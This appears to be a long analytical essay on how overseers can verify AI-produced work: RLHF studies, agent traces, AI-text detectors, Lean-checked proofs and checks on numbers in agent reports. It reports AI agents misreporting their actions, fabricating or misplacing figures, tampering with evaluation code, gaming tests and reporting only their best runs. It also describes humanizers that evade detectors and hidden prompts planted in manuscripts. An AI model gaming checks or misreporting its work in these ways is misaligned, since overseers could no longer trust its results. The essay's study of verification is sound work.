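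Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model that could handle it, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it stayed at around 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy barely rose above chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full passage.

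They tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human judgments. They found that in the programming task, the software had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Wen's team replied that missing information was part of the design, because human raters often can't check everything either. But the original paper didn't mention these restrictions and presented the training as standard.

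The evaluators accepted more wrong answers after training, and the critique doesn't change that. But the experiment doesn't show how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, because the reward models for the passages had no way to reward correctness. It is better evidence about training on work that raters can't check, such as a long report they have ten minutes to assess.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes fooled people far less often. Companies can do this for mathematics or programming, where software can check the result. Wang and colleagues point out that companies still need human ratings for tasks such as writing an engaging story. Training is therefore most likely to reward whatever raters like when nobody can easily check the answer.

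### Better systems are more often right

One objection to this argument is that systems that write better also tend to know more. On Compar:IA, models that used more formatting tended to rank higher (a correlation of 0.60), but the ranking is based on votes, and voters may favor formatting.

Even if wrong answers become more convincing, readers can still accept fewer of them if the system makes fewer mistakes. In the earlier example, the system before RLHF got 40 of 100 answers wrong and 30% of those looked convincing, so a reader accepted 12 wrong answers. If a newer system gets only 5 wrong and 70% of those look convincing, the reader accepts 3.5 on average. Someone who just wants good answers is better off with the newer system.

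But the reader now misses 70% of the mistakes instead of 30%. This matters for overseers, whose job is to catch the remaining mistakes. They have usually already chosen a system, so they need a feature that distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, rather than good systems from bad ones.

Length doesn't seem to be a good replacement for effort as a signal of credibility, even though people keep rewarding it. Later in the conversations Chen and colleagues studied, people compared two answers from the same model to the same message. They still gave the longer one more points, though the difference was smaller, at 1.84 points per standard deviation. The study didn't measure whether the longer answer was more accurate.

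### Checking what an agent did

An overseer might judge an answer better by looking at how the AI system reached it. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, often provide a trace, which records their actions and stated reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use traces from Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had only 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

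In their first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once and reviewed its work. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent had failed to find the child's ticket price and had estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In another task, according to the trace, the agent had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two.

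Participants found the traces long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter displays made by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The researchers tested each display on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

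People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A sensible plan is easy to recognise in a flowchart, but the mistakes were usually in how the agent carried out a step. The checklist included things the plan left out, such as an assumption that the family lived outside the state. It also took the longest to use, about 525 seconds per task compared with 390 for each of the others.

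For the last study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full trace and linked each requirement to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
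| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgments out of 48. The averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the two extra correct judgments came from rejecting fewer right answers. The new interface did save people time when they found a mistake.

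The new interface made people more confident when they were wrong. With the ordinary trace, they were noticeably less sure about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones, so their doubt was a useful reason to look again. With the new interface, they were about equally sure of both. This is weak evidence, because there were only 11 wrong acceptances in each condition. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect, plausibly, that people's confidence rose because the interface put a green tick beside every requirement that the agent's trace listed as met, even when it had not been met.

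## Whether a person wrote it: detection and disclosure

If good prose no longer shows that someone worked on a text, a reader can try to find out directly whether a person wrote it. A text's provenance, the record of who or what produced it, is separate from its quality, because a person can write nonsense and an AI system can write a correct proof. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI-written reviews of journal articles beat unusually good human ones on every measure they tried.

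### Does it matter who wrote it?

LessWrong's moderators think it matters whether a person wrote a text. Their policy on AI text draws on an essay which argues that such text is not testimony, because people who post an AI's words may not hold the beliefs those words express. Readers want to engage with the thinking behind the words, but if they ask why the poster is so confident about a claim, the poster might reread it and find that they aren't. On the EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, one commenter says that talking to people matters to them as much as the ideas do, so they want to know whose words they are reading.

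Another commenter there objects that a person can repeat an AI's faulty reasoning in their own words, or check and rework an AI's draft until it is sound and clear. Munger (2026) argues, as his title puts it, that *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*. A special issue of the journal he edits assumes that authors use AI at every stage. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) examines the proposal that editors should judge a peer review by its quality and not by how much of it a person typed. Ansari finds the proposal plausible but little studied.

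To test both views, suppose a pharmacist asks an AI system whether two drugs are safe together and posts its ten-page answer without reading it. Every claim happens to be correct. Someone who judges texts on their merits should accept the answer, but nobody knows it is correct until somebody checks all ten pages, and the pharmacist has left that to the readers. Someone who insists on a human author would reject a correct answer.

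If the pharmacist spent an afternoon checking each claim and offered to answer questions, most of the objection would disappear, even though the AI still wrote every word. If a computer could check the answer, as it can a formal proof, readers wouldn't need the pharmacist either. So for readers who want to know whether the claims are true, human authorship mattered mainly because it suggested that someone had checked them and would answer for them. Checking doesn't help the commenter who wants to talk to a person.

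### How detectors work

An AI detector estimates from a text's wording whether an AI system wrote it. Some detectors use a language model to measure how predictable each word is, since AI systems tend to choose likely words. The makers of commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero instead collect human texts, have AI systems write counterparts, and train a program to tell them apart. To detect AI-written reviews, the machine learning conference ICML hid instructions in white text in its 2026 manuscripts, so that an AI system asked to review one would leave a secret marker in the review.

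Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested five detectors on peer reviews. They took 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, before chatbots could have written them, and had AI models polish them or write new reviews of the same papers. They also ran some through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors. The table shows how many reviews the two commercial detectors labelled "AI".

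| Type of review | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0% | 1.0% |
| Written by a person, polished by AI | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| The same, after a humanizer | 3.6% | 65.6% |
| Written by AI | 100% | 96.7% |
| The same, after a humanizer | 44.6% | 86.7% |

The AI text here came from two older models. With newer models and more varied instructions, Pangram still caught 97% of the reviews AI wrote from a basic prompt, and wrongly labelled 3.1% of the polished ones. The best free detector caught only about 70% of fully generated reviews. The humanizer was less effective against Pangram than the table suggests, because Pangram called another 48% of the rewritten AI reviews "mixed". But GPTZero was much more likely to wrongly label a polished review after it had been through a humanizer.

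Newer tests consistently show that the best detectors almost never mistake human writing for AI writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, found that Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human texts. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model that they simply asked for a verdict, flagged one. Both caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, also found only one false flag in 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very few false "AI" labels on college admissions essays from before ChatGPT, but many more errors if "mixed" labels count as false flags.

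It is far less certain how much AI text detectors miss. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions rewrite human abstracts. Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a model from Meta. A detector learns the vocabulary of the models in its training data, so if a new model uses different words, its text can go undetected. When the researchers trained their own detector on Meta's earlier models, it caught only 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Running 23 detectors together, one for each version, caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged about one in eight human abstracts. Pangram has since replaced the version they tested. The new one may do better, but it could still miss text from models unlike those it was trained on.

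Light use of AI causes the most trouble for detection. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had an AI model refine 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the refined abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, compared with 3% of the polished reviews in Saha and colleagues' earlier study. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Saha and colleagues told the AI to preserve the structure and meaning, while Karr and colleagues asked it to improve the prose and make it sound more human. Many authors would call both "polishing", so whether an honest author is flagged may depend on how they worded the request. The detectors flagged fewer than 4% of the AI's versions after a humanizer had rewritten them. An author who openly accepts an AI's edits can therefore run a greater risk of being flagged than one who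 uses a humanizer to hide them.

Detectors can also miss AI-generated ideas when a person retells them. Desai and colleagues asked AI models to judge who had come up with a text's ideas as well as who had written its prose. When a person had written up an AI's ideas in their own words, six leading models identified the ideas as AI-generated in 30% to 98% of cases.

### What a 3% error rate does

Some conferences let reviewers use AI to polish their reviews but not to generate them. NeurIPS 2025 had over 75,000 reviews. Saha and colleagues point out that wrongly flagging 0.1% of them would mean 75 false accusations, and 3% would mean 2,250.

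The share of accusations that are false also depends on how many people break the rule. Suppose AI wrote 7,500 of the 75,000 reviews, and reviewers polished another 30,000 with AI and wrote the rest unaided. With Pangram's rates for newer models, the conference would catch 7,275 rule-breakers (97%) and accuse 930 honest reviewers (3.1% of the 30,000 who used AI to polish), so about one accusation in nine would be false. If AI wrote only 750 reviews, the conference would catch 728 rule-breakers with the same detector but still accuse 930 honest reviewers, so more than half of the accusations would be false.

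The risk may be much lower for whole papers. In 2026, the NeurIPS track for position papers rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, without review because Pangram had labelled large parts of them as AI-generated. Pangram judges a long paper in separate stretches. If each stretch of a polished paper had an independent 3% chance of a false label, the chance that at least six of ten stretches would be falsely labelled is about one in seven million. But as Saha and colleagues note, the errors may not be independent. An author whose natural style resembles an AI's could get a false label on every stretch.

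### Asking authors to say so

Many institutions ask people to declare their AI use. Ansari coded 55 policy documents, mostly from universities, and found that only four prohibit AI by default, 24 permit it with limits, and 14 leave the decision to staff. Of the 55, 31 define named categories of use. Of the 23 that take a position on AI detectors, 16 reject them, five treat a flag only as an indication, and one, from United Arab Emirates University, requires staff to use them. Nearly half of the documents are British and one person finalised all the codes, so the counts describe only this sample.

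Students often ignore the declarations. At one UK business school, 74% of students did not complete a mandatory one. In a survey of 94 people at a Brazilian law faculty, 71% said they don't indicate when they have used AI. Only about 65% reported using it, so some of the 71% had nothing to declare, but at least a third of respondents must have used AI without saying so.

A declaration about AI use is weak evidence if nobody can check it, and admitting to AI use can count against an author. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites experiments in which people judged the same text less accurate when it carried an "AI-generated" label, whether or not it was true. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* examined policies from ten publishers and conferences. All ten require authors to disclose AI use, but only the publisher Wiley states that disclosed use is not a reason for rejection, and none offers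 a procedure for appealing such a rejection.

People who don't disclose AI use often face no penalty. Munger writes that within two months, three journals asked him to review papers that AI had largely or substantially written. All three journals required disclosure, but each paper's disclosure was missing or incomplete. He told the editors, and none of them acted. Some said their publisher did not allow them to enforce the rule formally. Munger recognised the AI's writing by reading it, so he could be wrong about a particular paper, but the editors' replies show that the rule was weakly enforced. In Times Higher Education's *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, a guest editor writes that the chief editor's instruction was to treat suspicious reviews as genuine as long as the reviewers hadn't ticked the box for AI use.

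Even if most people disclosed their AI use honestly, reviewers wouldn't save much work. Naito points out that reviewers who can't verify disclosures still have to treat every submission as possibly AI-generated.

Munger would let editors reject a paper because its prose is below academic standards, without mentioning AI. He guesses that sending a paper to reviewers takes twenty times as long as rejecting it at once. Rejecting papers this way could save reviewers a lot of time now, but it will stop working once AI systems write better papers. An editor quoted in Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) looks for faults that better prose wouldn't fix, such as a formal apparatus that is never used or a promised argument that is never made. These take longer to find, but they count against a paper whether or not AI wrote it.

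### Two forums, two rules

LessWrong and the EA Forum have many of the same concerns but chose different rules. LessWrong used to ask authors to spend at least one minute per 50 words on AI-assisted text and to vouch for everything in it. It now requires them to put AI text in a visibly separate block that names the model. The rule covers text that a person wrote and an AI substantially edited, but not text that an AI only lightly edited or helped research. The site automatically rejects posts if the text outside these blocks scores too high on an AI detector. One critic on LessWrong calls the rule a ban on substantial AI help, but another user disputes that because authors can still post AI text in the blocks.

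The EA Forum also relied at first on authors to disclose their AI use, but some disclosed trivial uses while others claimed to have substantially edited posts they had barely touched. In July 2026 it dropped the disclosure requirement and began automatically labelling posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, based on their Pangram scores. Posts with low scores get no label, and authors can dispute a label with the moderators. Readers can use the labels to decide whether to read a post.

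A third proposal, *llm acceptable use policy* on the writer Gwern's website, would require people to improve any AI text before posting it, unless they present it as a sample of AI writing.

The AI researcher Neel Nanda objected to LessWrong's rule. He dictates a rough draft, has an AI system turn it into prose in his style, and edits the result. He proposed letting authors declare instead that they stand by a post as much as if they had written every word. A moderator replied that people, including many experienced users, are surprisingly bad at judging whether this is true of their own posts. But the moderators had no objection to the posts Nanda listed, all of which had scored zero on their detector.

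His case shows why it is hard to enforce such a rule with a detector. LessWrong wants to know whether the author stands behind the text, but a detector measures only the wording. It is likely to flag an AI draft that someone checked carefully but didn't reword, and it can miss one that someone reworded without checking. The EA Forum's labels have the same limitation, although a wrong label does less harm than a rejection.

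### When the reader already knows

For an editor who receives both human-written and AI-written manuscripts, knowing which are which may help in judging quality, if the AI-written ones are worse on average. It doesn't help an overseer who assigns work to AI agents, because "an AI wrote this" is true of all the work they receive, good and bad. Its likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1, so neither a perfect detector nor an honest disclosure would help the overseer distinguish good work from bad.

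Knowing where a particular claim came from can still be useful. If an agent reports that a repair will cost $40,000, the overseer can learn a lot by looking at the builders' quotes the figure is based on, but gains nothing by confirming that an agent wrote the sentence.

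## Evidence that is cheap to check and hard to fake

The builders' quotes are useful because the overseer can phone a builder and ask whether the repair costs $40,000. The call takes two minutes, and an agent that made up the figure would have to persuade the builder to confirm it. Evidence like this is checkable, meaning that a receiver can use it to test a claim with much less effort than it would take to produce or fake the evidence.

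Evidence is easy to check if the receiver can test it with little effort, and hard to fake if a sender would need a lot of effort to get a false claim past that test. Faking polish is the same activity as producing it, so polish lost its value as evidence once it became easy to produce. Checkable evidence stays just as informative when it becomes easy to produce, as long as false claims still fail the test. It also doesn't matter who or what produced the evidence, whereas senders in Vaccari's model have to produce the hard signal alone.

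Suppose the editor with fifty manuscripts had a test that 98% of good papers and 2% of bad ones pass. The likelihood ratio would be 49, so a pass would raise the odds that a paper is good from 1:4 to about 12:1, or a 92% chance. Better chatbots would weaken the test only if they helped more bad papers pass.

### Placing evidence by its two costs

*LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) sorts claims by how hard they are to verify. It is easy to verify that a formalised proof is sound or that code passes a particular test, but hard to verify that a human-written proof is sound or that code fulfils its specification. The table adds how hard evidence is to fake, and gives rough ratings on both measures for seven kinds of evidence.

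| Evidence | Cost of checking | Cost of getting a false claim past the check |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Minutes or hours of computing, plus reading the statement | Very high, because a false theorem has no valid proof |
| Test suite | Usually seconds or minutes of computing | Low if the sender has seen the tests, higher if not |
| Rerunnable analysis | Computing time, plus reading the code | Moderate, because the sender has to alter data or hide a choice in the code |
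| Verbatim quotation with its location | About a minute | High for invented words, low for words taken out of context |
| Forecast | Very low, but only after the event | Low for one lucky guess, high for a long public record |
| Literature review | Days, because the reader has to repeat the search | Low |
| Judgement of importance | Often years, if anyone can settle it at all | Low |

A forecaster who publishes a hundred forecasts in advance can't easily fake their accuracy, because they can't reveal only the ones that came true, as they could if they had kept the forecasts private.

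Literature reviews and judgements of importance are hard to check and easy to fake, and AI systems write both fluently. An overseer can sometimes ask for the work in a form that is easier to check, such as a review that quotes the passage behind each claim. Cunningham recommends asking an AI system for both an answer and a way to verify it.

### A proof too long to read

The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, and published it on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A person reading one line every five seconds, day and night, would need about two years and eight months to finish. Yet Lean's users and developers certified the proof as correct the next day in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean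 and Mathlib communities, 2026).

A small program called the kernel does the essential checking. It goes through a version of the proof that spells out every step, and accepts a step only if it follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. If one step fails, it rejects the proof. The joint statement gives four reasons for confidence:

1. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of formalised mathematics.
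2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same exported proof.
3. Two programs compared the theorem he had proved with Mathlib's statement and confirmed that they were the same, so he hadn't proved an easier theorem under a famous name.
4. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the exported proof.

Most of the checking took little time. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. In contrast, ravivakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, released a draft proof of a more general version of the hypothesis on the same day as Alpöge. It was written by a person, Alessandro Masullo, in ordinary mathematical prose. Another mathematician had studied it closely for months, and ravivakil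 could say only that it looked good so far.

The checkers are programs, so they can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spate of bugs that year in Lean's kernel and other checkers, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner hasn't seen an agent try this without being asked to. Using several checkers helps because they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof.

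Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge published no paper, only the code and a four-page note. Maier adds that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and almost all of them are wrong, so an eloquent note would have convinced few mathematicians. The kernel's result did not depend on how well the note was written.

A formal proof doesn't have to be laborious to be convincing. Hales (2026) says in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took some 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines formalising Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Although formal proofs now take much less work to produce, it is no easier to get a false theorem past the kernel.

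### The lines that people had to read

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what readers think it means. *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, a 2026 post on the blog Xena, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A short Lean version that looks right is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

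For the Riemann hypothesis, people had only about twenty lines to read, including the statements of four related theorems, according to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*. In words, Mathlib's version is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½.

The first version of the statement didn't exclude s = 1. The zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give it about −0.977. Two mathematicians noticed that if this arbitrary value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. The exclusion turned out to make no difference because the value isn't 0, but someone had to consider the case.

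People also had to look at the axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Someone could cheat by adding an axiom that implies the hypothesis and then "proving" the hypothesis in one line. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, but a person still has to recognise which ones are standard. Sutherland's list contained only the three standard axioms.

Reading the statement isn't always this quick. To know exactly what a recent AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups proves, a reader has to trust about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. Some Lean code doesn't state the result that people associate with it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. For around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem,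 and OpenAI never said that it did. In *Palomar*, Tao (2026) announced a public registry of Lean-verified results, partly because people who don't know Lean find it hard to tell what a piece of code proves.

### A correct theorem with a faulty explanation

A valid formal proof also doesn't show that the paper accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof used the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and the result compiled. The Lean proof is valid, but the written proof is still wrong.

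They found milder mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For example, one estimate in the paper is stronger than the closest one in the Lean code. They say the code can't show that the paper is right, though they don't claim that it is wrong. An overseer who plans to reuse a step from the paper should check that step separately.

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher, raises a more basic objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that people have verified in Lean, but considers his belief an appeal to authority because he hasn't studied the arguments himself. Anyone who relies on the joint statement is also appealing to authority, but it is better authority than a famous name because a doubter can download the files and repeat the checks.

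Friedman is right that checking a proof by computer doesn't bring understanding. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed the proof by computer in a day. Two days after the release, his guide for human readers was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove outright.

### Real numbers from the wrong run

Most work can't come with a formal proof, but an AI agent that runs experiments does leave files of results. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) found that searching these files for each number in the agent's report is almost useless as a check.

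The researchers used papers by nine AI agents, each of which had tried to write follow-ups to fifteen recent scientific papers. They traced 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results, and 158 came from the result the paper described. The remaining 53 were unsupported. Only 6 of them had no source in the agent's files. The other 47 were real values from the wrong place, such as a different experiment or statistic. After correcting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misplaced values.

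One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but that was the baseline method's score. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the 1.57 in the files was a time in seconds.

Searching the files for each reported value accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. The files contain so many numbers that a match is weak evidence. When the researchers changed the reported values slightly, so that they were certainly wrong, 88% still matched a number in the files.

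The researchers therefore built a program that also asks whether a match belongs to the right result:

1. It records each number with its context, which is the surrounding 160 characters or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
2. It looks for entries in the result files that round to the same value. It ignores the agent's prose and code, because a number there doesn't show that an experiment produced it, and it also ignores bulk data.
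3. It scores each match by how many words the entry's label and location share with the number's context.
4. It repeats the scoring with ten decoys, which are slightly higher or lower values in the same context.

The score is:

score = shared words ÷ √(distinct words in either × words in the number's context)

The program certifies a number only if its best match scores at least 0.12 and beats every decoy. One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", and this match scored 0.38, so the program certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, so the program didn't certify it.

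Of the 85 numbers the program certified, 78 (92%) came from the right result. But on held-out test submissions, it certified only about a third of the sound numbers. At those rates, a paper with 100 numbers would have about 66 sound ones. The program would certify 23, all but one correctly, and leave the overseer 77 to check, of which 44 would be sound. That would save about a quarter of the work, but an overseer who treated uncertified numbers as false would be wrong more often than right. A language model given the same evidence accepted nearly all the sound numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with the program's 7.

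These rates come from one set of tasks, and two members of the research team did all the labelling. A certified number can also come from a badly designed experiment. Based on their results, Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert numbers into a report directly from the result files instead of retyping them. They expect this simple change would prevent most of the misplaced values.

### Three proposals for research papers

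*Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) proposes replacing the research paper with a 1,500-word brief and an appendix of any length. Human reviewers would read only the brief and judge whether the work is worthwhile, whether the approach is convincing and whether the likely gains justify the effort. AI models would rerun the code, recompute the statistics and query the data again, then give the reviewers a checklist of the results. A submission would have to pass both the human review and the models' checks.

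One objection is that this rewards a good pitch. Kostakos replies that a brief would fail if nobody could trace its claims to a sound appendix, and that rerunning an analysis is a stronger check than a tired reviewer skimming the methods. That addresses false results, but not briefs that exaggerate the importance of true ones. Importance is the hardest thing in the table to check, and reviewers would be judging it from a short text that an AI system can write. Kostakos also leaves open who would audit the models.

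*AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, 2026) proposes keeping a shared record of readers' checks rather than changing what authors submit. One researcher may check a key step in a proof and another may run the code, but both usually keep the result to themselves, so the next reader starts again. In the shared record, each check would refer to a particular claim in a particular version of a paper.

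The record would grade checks by depth, from a note that the paper is relevant, through checking one component and running the supplied code, up to independent replication and successful use. This would prevent fifty quick endorsements from outweighing one detailed audit. Contributors would give their own judgement before seeing anyone else's. The system would also suggest what to check next, using a score such as:

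priority ∝ fit × uncertainty × value × neglect × independence × expected gain ÷ expected cost

"Fit" is how well the task suits the person, "neglect" is how little attention the claim has had, and "independence" is lower for a person who shares a lab or tools with the authors. Suppose two tasks differ only in expected gain and the time they take. A first attempt to reproduce a result has an expected gain of 60 and takes 20 hours, so it scores 3. A tenth summary of the same paper has an expected gain of 1 and takes an hour, so it scores 1.

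Zong and Zhang concede that different fields need different standards, and that even an entry marked "unverified" could make a worthless paper look respectable. They would label such papers as having no qualified evaluation. "I checked this step" is also weak evidence if nobody can inspect the check, because anyone can say it. They ask contributors to attach evidence and verify their identity privately, which helps, but someone has to read that evidence too. Calculating the score also requires a number for the claim's value, which is again a judgement of importance.

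Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that much of the work of checking a paper comes from its being written as prose. An author knows which experiment supports which claim and what each step assumes, but writes this up as a linear story, so every reader has to work out the structure again. Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with the paper, a diagram of claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions joined by links such as "supports" or "contradicts". A reader could then check one link without reading everything else. If a blueprint took the author ten hours and saved each of thirty readers one hour, it would save twenty hours overall.

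Ma acknowledges that making blueprints takes expert judgement, and intends them to help assess whether a claim is valid, not whether it is new or important. Blueprints also do more to make claims easier to check than to make them harder to fake. An AI system can link an irrelevant experiment to a claim as easily as it can write a misleading sentence, though a reader should spot the bad link sooner. Kostakos's appendix does more to deter faking, because the author has to supply code and data that produce the reported results.

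### Gamed tests, wrong specifications and missing runs

A sender who knows the test can try to pass it instead of meeting the goal. If a client checks a sorting program on three lists, a program that stores the three sorted lists will pass. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite studies in which AI agents tampered with the code that evaluated them, or exploited the test cases when the task was impossible. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, a model rewarded for passing the two easiest tests produced more wrong programs that human evaluators accepted as correct. A client can make this harder by keeping some tests secret or writing new ones after the program arrives, though checking then takes more work.

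A test that nobody can game may still test the wrong thing. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated this with Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0. Karazoupis wrote a misleading version of the conjecture that relied on this kind of subtraction instead of requiring the two primes to add up to the number exactly. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfied it for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written is true. Trying the number 20 by hand is enough to expose the problem. Ordinary software can fail in the same way if its specification has a drug dose in the wrong unit and the program passes every test of that specification.

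Omissions are harder to detect because a checker can examine only what the sender supplies. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 study, InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset, mentioning this only in passing or not at all. Once the researchers removed the selection that broke the task's rules, little of the claimed improvement remained. Suppose 20 identical runs differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best will be about 1.9 points above the average, so an agent that reports only that run seems to have found an improvement. A checker who reruns the code for the reported run will get the same score and learn nothing about the other 19.

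Recording every run in a log the agent can't edit would expose this kind of selection. The log wouldn't show an experiment the agent chose not to run, or a study it left out, as could happen with the hospital's report on night shifts. To find a missing study, the manager would have to search the literature, which is the work the report was supposed to save.

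## Supervised performance: what grading shows

Supervised performance is work that someone does under observation and without outside help, such as an invigilated exam, an oral defence or a work trial. Teachers mark essays only to find out about the students, so if they can't trust what students hand in, they can put them in a room without their phones and watch them work, which a journal editor can't do with authors.

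### What a mark is evidence of

A mark is evidence of a student's ability only if producing the work required that ability. This is the core of what assessment specialists call validity. Suppose a history teacher sets an essay to find out whether students can weigh conflicting sources. A student who couldn't do this was once unlikely to hand in an essay that did it well, unless someone else wrote it. A chatbot can now write that essay for anyone, so a good mark is much weaker evidence of the skill.

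*Validity matters more than cheating* (Dawson, Bearman and colleagues, 2024) argues that universities should treat the problem as one of validity and not mainly of misconduct. If the history teacher allows AI, students who use it aren't cheating, but their marks still don't show who can weigh sources. Some scholars count reading a condensed study guide in place of the set text as cheating, though a student who did so may still weigh sources well. Measures against cheating can even make marks less valid, for example if a disabled student can't work properly with the monitoring software. Ansari notes that when students ignore a ban on AI, people interpret the marks as if everyone had obeyed it.

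### Marks for work done at home

Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, studied 507,076 enrolments in 319 courses at a large public university in Texas between 2018 and 2025. He measured each course's exposure to AI by the share of its tasks that involved writing or coding, using syllabuses from three months before ChatGPT came out. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in courses with only such tasks than in courses with none. Few courses were at either extreme. In the average course, about 24% of tasks involved writing or coding, so the estimate implies an increase of about 3 points, from a starting share of 44%.

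The increase was almost entirely in courses where homework counted for a lot. If students had earned those grades by learning more with AI's help, they should have done better in exams too. Where homework carried less weight than in the median course, the 13-point difference shrank to about 2 points, which could be chance, while in the other courses it was about 18. Chirikov also repeated the analysis with oral presentations as a placebo, since a chatbot can't give one for a student. Courses with more presentations showed no unusual change in grades.

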